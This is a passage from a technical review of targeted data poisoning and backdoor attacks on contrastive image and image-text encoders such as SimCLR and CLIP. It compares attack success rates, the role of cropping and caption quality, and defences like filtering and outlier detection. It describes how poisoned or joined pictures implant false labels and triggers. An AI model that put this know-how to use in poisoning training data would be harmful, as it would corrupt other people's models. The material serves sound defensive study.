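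The attack relies on ordinary contrastive training, which already teaches the model to give two random crops of one picture similar representations. If a picture has the dog photograph on the left and a photograph of a basketball on the right, one crop may show the dog and the other the basketball. Training then makes their representations more similar, as the attacker wants, without the attacker having to optimise anything.

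Random crops rarely separate the two photographs cleanly. If each crop is square, with an area equally likely to be anything from 8% to 100% of the picture, which is roughly how the experiments cropped, two crops land entirely on opposite halves about once in 600 tries. The main experiment went through 500 joined pictures 300 times, so this would have happened around 250 times. Crops that fall mostly on one half or the other presumably add to the effect. A false caption is much more efficient, because it pulls the target image towards the chosen class every time the model trains on that image and caption.

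Liu and colleagues placed the target image on the left, right, top or bottom of the joined picture, and found that mixing these arrangements worked better than using only one. Carlini and Terzis had argued that variety should help with captions, but had not measured its effect. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, any single arrangement succeeded in four to six of ten trials, and a mixture of all four succeeded in eight. With Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs, single arrangements succeeded two to four times in ten, and the mixture succeeded seven times in ten.

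### Results on small images

Liu and colleagues trained SimCLR encoders on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with every image resized to 32 × 32 pixels. They poisoned 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. They then trained one-layer classifiers, much like linear probes, on three other datasets. STL10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, Facemask has two classes (mask or no mask), and EuroSAT has ten classes of satellite image.

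Each trial used a random target image, a random wrong class and 50 reference images from that class. Each setting had ten trials, and the success rate is the share in which the classifier gave the target image the chosen label. For comparison, Liu and colleagues adapted the gradient matching attack of *Witches' Brew* and Carlini's chain of blended images, both from other kinds of learning.

The table gives the number of successes in ten trials.

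| Classifier's task | Encoder's training data | PoisonedEncoder | Blended images | *Witches' Brew* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| STL10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Facemask | CIFAR-10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Facemask | Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| EuroSAT | CIFAR-10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| EuroSAT | Tiny-ImageNet | 4 | 2 | 0 |

With only ten trials per method, a single row is weak evidence of how the methods differ: eight successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%. Across all rows, PoisonedEncoder succeeded in 43 of 60 trials and blended images in 27, a gap too large to attribute to chance. *Witches' Brew* succeeded in three, but ordinary classifier errors would produce about two apparent successes without any poison.

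*Witches' Brew* failed even though Liu and colleagues gave it a clean encoder and the loss function, information their own attacker lacks. They also measured the average similarity between the target and reference images, which the optimisation problem is meant to maximise. In the CIFAR-10 and STL10 setting, it was 0.18 without an attack, 0.26 with *Witches' Brew*, 0.46 with blended images and 0.69 with PoisonedEncoder, which also changed the most labels.

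Replacing SimCLR with MoCo lowered the attack's success rate from 0.8 to 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and raised it from 0.7 to 0.8 on Tiny-ImageNet. Success rates across three encoder architectures ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. With so few trials, these differences of one or two successes are noise, so the attack probably doesn't depend on a particular model.

Ordinary accuracy barely changed in most settings. On STL10, for example, it was 71.8% with a clean CIFAR-10 encoder and 71.5% with a poisoned one. Poisoned Tiny-ImageNet encoders did three to four points better on EuroSAT than the clean encoder, but all three comparisons use the same clean figure, which may have been unusually low.

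The largest test used the full ImageNet dataset, with Facemask as the classifier's task, and the attack's success rate was 0.7. The poison rate was still 1%, or nearly 13,000 images, so this test can't show whether the 500 images used on CIFAR-10 would have been enough.

### Why "dog" was a hard label to force

Liu and colleagues also tried each of the ten STL10 classes as the chosen label, with one target image from each of the other nine classes. For most labels, the attack succeeded every time. It succeeded in five of nine trials for "monkey" (0.56) and one of nine for "dog" (0.11).

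Their explanation is that the classifier was bad at recognising dogs and monkeys, labelling only 49.5% of ordinary dog pictures and 54.2% of monkey pictures correctly. PoisonedEncoder makes the encoder represent the target image more like pictures of dogs, but if the classifier mislabels many of those pictures, the target image gets the same wrong label. The attack may therefore have changed the encoder as intended without producing the chosen label.

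Accuracy explains the "monkey" result quite well but the "dog" result less well. If each target image were as likely to be labeled "dog" as an ordinary dog picture, nine trials would produce at most one success only about 2% of the time. Perhaps the reference images as a group lay on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary, which would make nearly every attempt fail.

Classifiers were more accurate on EuroSAT than on STL10, yet the attack worked less often on EuroSAT, so class accuracy doesn't explain that difference either. Success also depended on the target's true class. Images of deer, birds and dogs were easier to relabel than images of ships and aeroplanes. Liu and colleagues suspect that the encoder represents some classes more robustly, but they didn't test this.

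### One per cent against one in a million

PoisonedEncoder's poison rate was 10,000 times that of the three-pair attack on CLIP. This difference can't all be attributed to the missing captions, because nearly everything else differed as well.

| | False captions, CLIP | PoisonedEncoder, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 3 million | 50,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 3 | 500 |
| Poison rate | 0.0001% | 1% |
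| Image size in pixels | 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 |
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18, a smaller version |
| Passes through the data | 30 | 300 |
| Labels the classifier can give | 1,000 | 2 or 10 |
| Success rate | About 40% | 50% to 90% |

Dataset size accounts for a factor of 60 in the gap between the two poison rates. The remaining factor of about 167 comes from using 500 poisoned images instead of three. This may exaggerate the gap, since 1% was a default setting and not a minimum. Liu and colleagues found that success rises with the poison rate and then levels off, so fewer than 500 images might have worked nearly as well.

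Some of the differences favour PoisonedEncoder. Its target label had to beat only one or nine others, while the CLIP attack's had to beat 999. The PoisonedEncoder attacker also knew what kind of pictures the user would have, because the reference images came from the test portion of the dataset used for the user's classifier. An attacker who can use captions needs to know only the name of a class.

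*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* re-examines six attacks on image-only models and likewise rates PoisonedEncoder as highly sensitive to the downstream task.

*TraceGuard* (2026) pairs the joined pictures from PoisonedEncoder with sentences naming a class, and trains an image-text model on them. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, though this doesn't show how few pictures would have been enough. Captions also have a disadvantage for the attacker, because they give the developer something to check that images alone don't. Two filters that used the captions each reduced the attack's success to zero and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

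### Five defences and what they cost

Liu and colleagues tested one defence before training, three during training and one afterwards, mostly with STL10 as the classifier's task.

The first defense removes duplicate images, sorts the rest into 100 clusters by their pixels and discards the four tightest clusters. It relies on all the poisoned pictures containing the same target image. It worked well against the basic attack, but it missed nearly all the poisoned pictures when the attacker anticipated the check and varied them, and the attack still often succeeded.

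Stopping training early also lowered the attack's success rate, because the encoder needs time to bring the embeddings of the target and reference images together. But it needs the same time to learn useful embeddings, so accuracy fell too.

The third defence was bagging, a voting scheme whose models each train on a random sample of the data. Liu and colleagues trained 100 encoders on 500 images each. The attack never succeeded, but accuracy on STL10 fell from about 71% to 43% with CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 42% with Tiny-ImageNet. They report these losses as 39% and 35%, which are relative to the original accuracy.

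Bagging's success is a little surprising because, at a poison rate of 1%, a sample of 500 images contains about five poisoned ones, so almost every encoder trained on some poison. Such schemes get their formal guarantees by keeping most of the voting encoders free of poison, which can't be why bagging worked here. Five joined pictures were probably too few to shift the target image's embedding, even though they made up the same 1% of the sample. Encoders this weak may also have failed to give the chosen label for the same reason that "dog" was hard to force.

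Training without random cropping removes the step that the attack is thought to rely on. Attack success fell to 0.1, but accuracy also fell, to 39% and 38%, a larger loss than with bagging. This is weak evidence that the attack depends on cropping, because it might have failed on such an inaccurate encoder with or without cropping.

The last defence continues training a finished encoder on clean images. It lowered the attack's success rate without lowering accuracy, and is the most attractive of the five defences if clean images are available. Liu and colleagues trained for 300 more passes over images they knew to be clean. A developer whose data came from the web would first have to check a large set of images by hand, and contrastive learning was supposed to avoid that work.

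### Backdoors and the role of cropping

Research on backdoors offers better evidence about cropping and shows another way a patch can affect an image-only model. Saha and colleagues pasted a patch onto half the pictures of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. A classifier built on a version of MoCo then gave the chosen label to an average of 461 patched test images from other classes, compared with 23 for a clean encoder. The effect almost vanished at a poison rate of 0.05%. On the full ImageNet dataset, they produced a backdoor by patching every picture of one class, or 0.1% of the data.

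Saha and colleagues think the encoder uses the patch as a shortcut for matching two crops that both show it. Since the patch appears only on pictures of one class, the encoder comes to associate it with that class. When they showed the patch in only one of the two crops, the number of wrong labels dropped from 461 to 52. The backdoor therefore doesn't seem to work like PoisonedEncoder, with the patch in one crop and the object in the other.

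Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, designed a backdoor that does depend on separating the two. Their method, CorruptEncoder, puts an object from the chosen class and a trigger into an unrelated background picture. It arranges them to maximise the probability

$$p=\frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds,$$

where s is the side of a square crop and S is its largest possible value. The term $p_1(s)$ is the chance that one crop lies inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ is the chance that the other contains the whole trigger and none of the object. The formula assumes that both crops have the same size.

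With 650 poisoned pictures (0.5%) and only three reference images, the backdoor succeeded between 72% and 96% of the time on four tasks. Ordinary accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of the clean encoder's. Zhang and colleagues then changed how the encoder's training altered its images:

| Change to training | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 89.9% |
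| Cropping only, no other alterations | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| Other alterations only, no cropping | 31.1% | 2.0% |
| Two crops from neighbouring regions | 56.3% | 0.9% |

The second row shows that a much weaker encoder can still have the backdoor, and the last row shows that a fairly good one can lose it if the two crops rarely separate the object from the trigger. Together they are strong evidence that the attack works through cropping, which the experiment of Liu and colleagues could only suggest. Taking neighbouring crops lowered accuracy by about five points. It might well stop PoisonedEncoder too, except where a crop straddles the join, but Zhang and colleagues report results only for their own backdoors.

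### Conflicting scores for PoisonedEncoder

Papers on backdoors often compare against PoisonedEncoder, and their figures for it range from near zero to nearly 97%. Much of that spread is because they measured different things.

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) tested PoisonedEncoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and found that 11.1% of images with a trigger received the chosen label, about what guessing among ten classes would give. This doesn't contradict the 0.8 success rate in the original experiment because, as Li and colleagues point out, PoisonedEncoder was built to change the label of particular images without a trigger.

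Liu and colleagues also built a backdoor version, which joins reference images to various pictures that carry a trigger. It succeeded 96.5% of the time at a poison rate of 1%, with a CIFAR-10 encoder and STL10 as the task. Zhang and colleagues tested a backdoor version on encoders trained on ImageNet-100, at a poison rate of 0.5%. It succeeded 44% to 77% of the time across four tasks, with one chosen class for each, but as little as 7% of the time with other classes on one of those tasks. They attributed its weakness to a layout chosen without theoretical guidance and to repeated backgrounds in the reference images, which the encoder can link to the trigger instead of the object. Their test also used a lower poison rate than Liu and colleagues' test, and gave the attacker three reference images instead of 50.

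Li and colleagues propose an attack, CTRL, that spreads a faint pattern across the entire picture so that cropping can't easily remove it. In their introduction, they claim a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10 with no more than 1% of the data poisoned. In their main comparison, with 1% poisoned, the attack succeeded between 62% and 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and between 20% and 39% on ImageNet-100.

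### Recent work

Later attacks have returned to the two-level problem that Liu and colleagues avoided. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) trains a stand-in encoder and alternates between updating it and improving the trigger. The attacker hopes that a trigger that still works after this simulated training will also work after the real training. This method suits backdoors because the attacker can design the trigger. In targeted poisoning, the target image is fixed, so the attacker could optimise only the pictures around it.

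Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* that earlier backdoors were weak because the encoder still represents a picture of a panda with a trigger as a panda. Their poisoned pictures place a reference image beside an unrelated picture carrying the trigger, so that training also teaches the encoder to ignore the unrelated content. With at most 0.5% of the data poisoned, this raised success rates on ImageNet-100 by 1.2 to 45.9 percentage points over earlier methods. A targeted attack needs this step less, because the content the encoder would have to ignore is the target image itself, which the encoder can memorise.

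Both of these methods are backdoors. No new trigger-free targeted attack on image-only models seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so PoisonedEncoder's experiments on 32 × 32 pixel images are still the main evidence. Nobody appears to have repeated them with the larger images and datasets that current image-only models use.

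## Conditions under which targeted poisoning succeeds or fails

Targeted poisoning takes far fewer examples with false captions than with joined pictures, but it can still fail. The three-pair attack by Carlini and Terzis failed in about 60% of attempts, while reported success rates reach 100% in some later experiments on undefended image-text models. The experiments differ in the number of poisoned pairs, caption wording, training length and how the training software processes each image. Researchers have tested some of these conditions on targeted poisoning itself, but have directly tested others only with backdoors.

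### Success rates without a defence

Most of the later figures come from papers on defences, which report results for an undefended model as a comparison. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman trained CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions, with 50 false captions for each of 16 target images, and 93.75% of the targets received the chosen label. *Better Safe than Sorry*, by the same three researchers, reports the same rate on one million and on three million pairs from that dataset. The rate was 62.5% on both COCO and Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with descriptions of individual regions.

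These percentages are 15 of 16 images and 10 of 16, each from a single training run, with 95% confidence intervals of 72% to 99% and 39% to 82%. A gap this large between one run of each kind would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Combining both pairs of runs gives 30 of 32 against 20 of 32, a gap that would arise by chance much less often, though images in the same run may not succeed or fail independently.

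The poison rates are easy to misread because they can cover one target or all targets together. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report 0.005%, or 50 pairs in a million, which is the rate for one target. All 16 targets together had 800 poisoned pairs, or 0.08% of the data. *Better Safe than Sorry* reports 0.05% without specifying which it means. Its threat model limits the attacker to 0.05% of the dataset, which suggests a total. But the paper also treats 0.05% as a high rate that calls for a stronger setting of the earlier defence. As a total, 0.05% of a million would be only 31 pairs per target, fewer than the 50 in the earlier test, so the rate per target seems more likely. The table shows both readings.

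| Training data | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per target | Passes | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions sample, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman | 1 million | 50 | 24 | 15 of 16 |
| Conceptual Captions sample, *Better Safe than Sorry* | 1 million | 31 or 500 | 48 | 15 of 16 |
| Conceptual Captions, same paper | 3 million | 94 or 1,500 | 48 | 15 of 16 |
| COCO, same paper | 80,000 | 2.5 or 40 | 48 | 10 of 16 |
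| Visual Genome, same paper | About 108,000 | 3.4 or 54 | 48 | 10 of 16 |

(The paper prints the size of Visual Genome as 10,877 images, which appears to be missing a digit.)

If the lower counts are right, two or three pairs per target were often enough on COCO, and three were often enough on a dataset nearly 40 times as large. If the higher counts are right, 40 pairs on COCO did worse than 50 pairs on a dataset 12 times its size, so something other than dilution must be responsible. A model trained on 80,000 photographs of everyday scenes probably represents many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes poorly. The false captions could then move the target image without moving it close enough to the intended class description. "Dog" may have been hard to force on image-only models for a similar reason.

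Targeted poisoning remained more effective on these small datasets than a simple backdoor did. A backdoor that placed a visible patch in 0.05% of the pairs succeeded 100% of the time on both versions of Conceptual Captions, but only 31% of the time on COCO and 1.3% on Visual Genome. Conditions that make a backdoor fail therefore won't necessarily stop a targeted attack.

Success also rises with the number of poisoned pairs per target, then levels off. The undefended models of Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman gave every target image its chosen label with either 512 or 10,000 pairs per target. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, where the captions were chosen more carefully, the success rate levelled off at 35 pairs per target.

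### Altering images and captions during training

Developers often alter training images at random on every pass, a practice called data augmentation. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman cropped, flipped and blurred the images, changed their colours and turned some grey. They also swapped, deleted and replaced words in the captions. They tested the effect of these changes on targeted poisoning with 100,000 training pairs, 15 poisoned pairs and 30 passes.

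| Training | Targeted success | Backdoor success | Linear probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 75% | 42.3% | 62.1% |
| With altered images and captions | 12.5% | 0.33% | 72.9% |

The paper doesn't state how many target images this test used. The percentages fit six of eight images and one of eight, or 12 of 16 and two of 16. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time with eight images and 0.1% with 16. Each target presumably had its own 15 poisoned pairs, as in the paper's other experiments. Another table lists a backdoor rate of 37.5% instead of 42.3% for the same ordinary training, so repeated runs may vary by at least a few percentage points.

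Here the encoder's accuracy rose by more than ten points while the attack became weaker, so damage to the encoder doesn't explain the weaker attack. It might explain why several measures stopped PoisonedEncoder, the image-only attack, because those measures also made the encoder much worse.

There are at least two plausible explanations. With random alterations, the model rarely trains on exactly the same picture and caption twice, which makes the link between them harder to memorise. The alterations also help the encoder learn what dogs have in common, so the dog photograph may be harder to separate from other dogs. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman altered images and captions together, and their test can't show which mattered more.

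RoCLIP's developers describe augmentation as helpful but not a full defence, and later results support that caution. RoCLIP itself includes augmentation, yet *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that 17 of 24 targeted attacks using its improved captions succeeded against RoCLIP.

### How often the model trains on the poisoned pairs

In the RoCLIP paper, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman write that a model must train on the poisoned pairs "consistently" for the attack to work. This seems to conflict with *Better Safe than Sorry*, where they write that training on the pairs once can be enough.

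RoCLIP's results support the first statement. It interrupts training on the false pairs by replacing each image's own caption in every third pass. In the test with 100,000 pairs, this reduced targeted success from 75% to zero even without altered images. At RoCLIP's usual settings, the model still trained on the false pairs in 20 of the 30 passes. With 15 pairs, that is about 300 poisoned views per target, more than three times the 90 views that were enough for a 40% success rate in Carlini and Terzis's experiment. A shortage of poisoned views therefore can't explain the failure, so the other 10 passes must have undone much of the effect.

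The second statement rests mainly on a plot of image-caption similarity. After one pass through the training data at a poison rate of 0.01%, the poisoned pairs had become about as similar as the clean ones. This shows that the model can fit false pairs quickly, but not that the target images had received their chosen labels. After one pass, even the clean pairs may not fit very well.

An experiment in the RoCLIP paper helps to reconcile the two. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman measured all similarities after the first pass and asked how many clean pairs a developer would lose by setting a similarity threshold that removed 75% of the poisoned ones. If we read their rates as rates per target, as in their main experiment, the results were:

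| Poisoned pairs per target | Clean pairs lost |
|---|---|
| 50 | 15.7% |
| 100 | 44.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.3% |

Whether one pass over the training data is enough for the encoder to learn the poisoned pairs probably depends on how many there are per target. With 50, most still fit badly after one pass, while with 1,000, the best-fitting quarter fit better than nearly all the clean pairs. All the pairs for a target contain the same image, so with 1,000 pairs the encoder trains on that image 1,000 times in a single pass.

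*Better Safe than Sorry* also tests very small training steps. After five passes on images alone and text alone, the researchers trained on image-caption pairs for one pass at a hundredth of the normal learning rate, which sets the size of each step. They then selected the pairs that fit best, and this selection included 0.09% of the poisoned pairs. After a second pass at the same rate, it included 6.8%. These figures again measure similarity, but they suggest that even slight additional exposure matters.

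*ToxicTextCLIP* provides the most direct evidence because it tracked labels. Its targeted attack reached a 50% success rate by the second pass over a million pairs. By then, with 35 pairs per target, the model had trained on each target image about 70 times. So the two statements about exposure are compatible, because a model can learn a false link within a pass or two and lose it if later passes contradict it. Success after exactly one pass has not yet been shown, especially with only a few pairs.

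### Model size

The only evidence on model size comes from Carlini and Terzis's backdoor test, in which the attack always failed on models with one million parameters and always succeeded on models with 30 million.

The larger models were also more accurate, so the results don't isolate the effect of size. A small model may lack the capacity to learn a general rule linking a patch to a label. Targeted poisoning requires it to memorise one image, which might need less capacity. In that case, small models would be less protected against targeted poisoning than the backdoor results suggest. But a larger model can more easily store an exception without changing how it classifies other dogs, which should help both attacks.

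Even the largest model in this test was small compared with production systems. *Better Safe than Sorry* tried its defence on a second type of image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/32, and no targeted attack succeeded. The paper doesn't give the success rate for that encoder without the defence, so we can't tell whether the encoder made any difference.

### Caption quality

Captions found by searching for a class name can be misleading because their other details may suggest a different subject. "A hare on a dinner plate", for example, might pull an image partly towards food. *ToxicTextCLIP* tested how much the attack could gain from better captions. For "hare" and "bucket", the two classes the paper examines closely, more than half of the available captions scored poorly for how well their incidental content fit the class.

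For the improved attack, the researchers favoured captions whose incidental details suited the chosen class, and used a language model to generate more of them. They trained CLIP for ten passes on a million pairs each from Conceptual Captions and YFCC. They picked 24 target images at random, assigned each a random ImageNet class, and used 35 captions per image. They compared the results with those from captions chosen by an earlier method.

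| Training data | Earlier captions | Better-fitting captions |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 15 of 24 (62.5%) | 23 of 24 (95.83%) |
| YFCC | 16 of 24 (66.67%) | 22 of 24 (91.67%) |

The difference on Conceptual Captions would arise by chance about 1% of the time, and the one on YFCC about 7%. Both differences are in the same direction, so caption quality probably affects targeted poisoning. Such an effect would also fit the geometry of the attack, since captions that cluster around the average class description pull the image towards it more directly.

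The results give little evidence about which part of the method helped more. Choosing existing captions more carefully and generating new ones each raised the number of successes on Conceptual Captions from 15 to 20 or 21 when used alone. The paper's text and table differ on which change produced which number, but a difference of one image would be meaningless anyway.

The earlier captions did worse in *ToxicTextCLIP* than in the experiment by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, which reached 93.75% on a sample of the same size from the same dataset. But that experiment used 50 captions per target and 24 passes, so its model trained on each target image 1,200 times, compared with 350 in *ToxicTextCLIP*. Better captions may matter most when an attacker has few pairs or the model trains only briefly, because enough ordinary captions leave little room for improvement.

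Poisoning with better captions may still reduce clean accuracy. On YFCC, it fell from 11.01% without an attack to 9.02% with the better captions and 9.49% with the earlier ones, but single runs could differ by that much without any poison.

### The choice of target and label

Random images and labels are a fair test, but a real attacker may be able to choose an easier combination. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *MP-Nav* that attacks using randomly chosen concepts often underperform, and sometimes fail because the clean examples dilute the effect of the poisoned ones. Their method pairs concepts that are already similar in meaning and selects examples that should keep their effect during training. They report that it significantly strengthened two existing attacks on tasks such as image search and question answering.

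Those tasks and attacks link one concept with another, so the attacker can choose from many pictures. In targeted poisoning, the attacker usually wants to change the label of one specific image and can't substitute another. The finding about similar concepts could still carry over, because a label close to the true class requires a smaller change in the embedding.

The two-dimensional example of the dog photograph shows why. With the dog description at 10° and the basketball description at 80°, the photograph had to turn past 45° to change its label. If the chosen label were "wolf", with a description at 30°, the photograph would only have to turn past 20°. The clean data might offset some of this advantage, since a model trained on many photographs of dogs and wolves has to learn to tell them apart.

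Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman also expected attacks between similar classes to be harder to defend against. They tried eight combinations, including cat and dog, bee and butterfly, and football and basketball, and report that their defence still worked. They point out that an attacker limited to similar classes has far fewer targets and labels to choose from. The experiment doesn't compare similar and dissimilar labels on an undefended model, so it doesn't measure the effect of label choice.

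The choice of label seems to matter a good deal. In Carlini's semi-supervised experiments, the success rate ranged from 25% to 85% depending on the chosen label. The CLIP experiments described here tried only one label per target image, so they offer no comparable set of trials. Their 40% success rate for three pairs is therefore an average over random combinations of image and label, and an attacker who can choose the label may do better.

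### Crops, compressed copies and other photographs

In the standard experiment, the test image is the same picture that the attacker put into the training data. In practice, a user may submit a copy that a website has cropped, resized or compressed. Carlini and Terzis did not test whether the wrong label carries over to such copies, and neither did Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman in their two papers.

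The attack seems to work even when the test image differs very slightly from the poisoned training images. Carlini and Terzis report that adding slight random noise to the poisoned images doesn't weaken the attack, although they give no figures. Light compression might have a similarly small effect. Resizing may also matter less than it seems, because CLIP converts every image to a fixed size before embedding it.

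A tight crop is different because it can remove much of the picture. The augmentation test suggests that large changes may matter, since the attack usually failed when the model trained on altered versions of the image and was then tested on the original. But the captions changed too, and training on the original and testing on crops could give a different result.

Results from related attacks favour the attacker, but they don't settle the question for CLIP. The five-image attack on face recognition also affected close variants of the chosen input. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) says that ShadowCast, which attacks models that generate text about images, is effective under realistic augmentation and compression. Unlike targeted poisoning, which has to change a model's answer for one picture, ShadowCast changes its behaviour on ordinary inputs of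 a certain kind.

Another photograph of the same dog would probably keep its correct label unless it looked nearly identical, because the attack pairs several captions with one picture and doesn't train the model to apply them to other views. Ordinary accuracy stayed about the same in poisoned models, which rules out widespread errors but could easily miss errors limited to images like the target. If ten photographs closely resembling the target received the wrong label in a test set of 50,000, accuracy would fall by only 0.02 percentage points.

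Yang, He and colleagues did affect new photographs when they paired false captions with many different pictures of aeroplanes. This suggests that an attacker who wanted to mislabel one object from every angle would need varied pictures of it. Such an attack would fall between targeted poisoning and an attack on a whole class.

### Correct captions for the same image

If the clean data already contained the target image with a true caption, training on that pair would pull the image's embedding back towards the correct class. This could happen with popular photographs, which often appear on many websites. The main experiments did not test this case, because the models trained on the target images only with false captions.

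The earlier rough calculation for the dog photograph can be extended to include more true captions. With three false captions around 80° and one true caption at 10°, the photograph settled at 64°, still on the basketball side of the boundary. With two true captions it would settle at about 53°, and with three at about 44.5°, just on the dog side. In this simplified calculation, an equal number of true captions roughly cancels the false ones.

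In real training, true and false captions may not have equal influence. A true caption agrees with thousands of other dog pairs, which should help the model learn it quickly. A false caption starts with a much lower probability, so it changes the model more at first. An experiment could settle this by adding correctly captioned copies of each target image one at a time, but neither Carlini and Terzis nor Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman ran one. If the calculation is even roughly right, a private photograph that appears nowhere else would be an easier target than a famous one.

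### Training on clean data afterwards

Developers often continue training a finished model on new data, which might weaken a false link the model learned earlier. *ToxicTextCLIP* tested this on targeted poisoning by fine-tuning each poisoned model for ten passes on 100,000 clean pairs, a tenth of the original amount, using the CleanCLIP repair procedure.

| Original training data and captions | Successes before | Successes after |
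|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions, earlier captions | 15 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Conceptual Captions, better-fitting captions | 23 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| YFCC, earlier captions | 16 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| YFCC, better-fitting captions | 22 of 24 | 20 of 24 |

All four rates fell, but total successes dropped only from 76 to 63, so about five in six of the successful attacks survived. This is less surprising given that the clean data presumably did not include the target images, and so contained nothing that directly contradicted the false captions. The model could keep assigning the false label to one photograph while improving on everything else.

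Yang, He and colleagues report a more favourable result from training on clean data after poisoning. They poisoned OpenAI's pretrained CLIP model by fine-tuning it, so the false link was added after the model's embeddings were well established. According to Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, the clean training also used about as much data as the poisoned fine-tuning. Both differences could make the link easier to remove than one a model has learned from the start.

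### Strength of the evidence

| Condition | Effect on targeted poisoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More poisoned pairs per target | Raises success, then levels off | Fairly strong; several targeted experiments |
| Random changes to images and captions | Lowers success | Moderate; one targeted test with a large effect but few images |
| More passes over the poisoned pairs | Raises success | Moderate; one targeted test tracked labels, others tracked similarity |
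| Passes that replace the false captions | Lowers success | Moderate; targeted tests by one group, with weaker results against better captions |
| Larger model | Probably raises success | Weak; the direct test used backdoors |
| Captions that fit the chosen class better | Raises success | Moderate; targeted tests on two datasets with 24 images each |
| Chosen label similar to the true class | Probably raises success | Weak; related attacks that link whole concepts |
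| Slight noise in the image | Little effect | Weak; a report without figures |
| Crop, stronger compression or another photograph | Unclear | Indirect; none of the main targeted experiments tested it |
| Correctly captioned copies in the training data | Probably lowers success | A rough calculation only |
| Later training on clean data | Lowers success somewhat | Moderate; four targeted comparisons, with better results for poison added by fine-tuning |

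## Defences before, during and after training

Targeted poisoning is hard for a developer to detect. If three pairs in a dataset of three million are poisoned, someone who checks 10,000 pairs at random has only a 1% chance of seeing any of them. The poisoned images share no trigger, so searching for a repeated pattern won't help. The trained model also does as well as usual on accuracy tests, unless a test includes the target image.

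The poisoned pairs share that one image, but this is weak evidence of poisoning because popular photographs also appear many times online with different captions. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman point out that removing duplicate images doesn't reliably stop the attack. Hashes, which protect web datasets against replaced images, can't detect a caption that was false from the start.

Developers can still try to remove the false pairs before training, keep the model from learning them during training, or repair the model afterwards.

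### Comparing each image with its caption

The simplest filter scores how well each image matches its caption and discards every pair below some threshold. Yang, He and colleagues use a CLIP model already trained on clean data to calculate the score, which is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the caption's. A dog photograph with a caption about basketball should score low.

They tested the filter on their own attacks, which used false captions and no trigger, so the test was close to targeted poisoning. They report that the filter weakened the attacks significantly and preserved the model's ordinary performance. But they were fine-tuning an existing CLIP model, so they already had a model to do the scoring. A developer training from scratch on web data may not have one they can trust.

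Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried the filter without a trusted model. They scored the pairs with the model they were training, after its first pass through the data. They call this a "cheating experiment" because they set the threshold using their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned, which a real developer would not have. Even with this advantage, at 50 poisoned pairs per target, removing 75%, 85% or 95% of the poisoned pairs also removed 15.7%, 23.3% or 38.1% of the clean pairs, respectively.

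They then trained new models on the data that remained after the first two of these thresholds. At the 85% threshold, each target image would have had seven or eight poisoned pairs left on average. More than half of the targets still received the chosen label, and zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 24.0%. (The text gives the attack success rate as 53.84% and the table as 58.3%. Neither is possible with 16 targets, but they match 7 of 13 and 7 of 12, so a few targets may have dropped out of the count.)

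A filter can therefore catch most of the poisoned pairs and still fail. This also happened in a backdoor experiment in *CleanCLIP*, which adapted a detection method from supervised learning. The method found about 65% of the 1,500 pairs with a patch trigger, but the backdoor still succeeded 99.89% of the time, compared with 99.94% without the defence.

### Looking for isolated embeddings

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* takes a different approach. It starts from the finding that backdoored examples have unusually few close neighbours among the embeddings, and uses standard outlier detectors to find them. One of these is the simplified local outlier factor. For an example q, it is

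$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)},$$

where $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours of q, and k-dist is the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 0.6 for q and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the score is 3, which means that q lies in a much emptier region than its neighbours do. An example in a region of even density scores about 1.

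A second detector, dimensionality-aware outlier detection, raises each ratio to a power that depends on how quickly the number of examples grows with distance from that neighbour. With a power of 2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25. The power varies because the same gap can be ordinary in one part of the embedding space and unusual in another.

The method is fast enough for real datasets, taking about 15 minutes on four GPUs to clean a dataset the size of Conceptual Captions. It also found an accidental backdoor in the original, unpoisoned version of that dataset. The researchers report high accuracy in detecting backdoors. They aim to detect targeted poisoning too, but the low-density finding the method relies on comes from backdoored examples.

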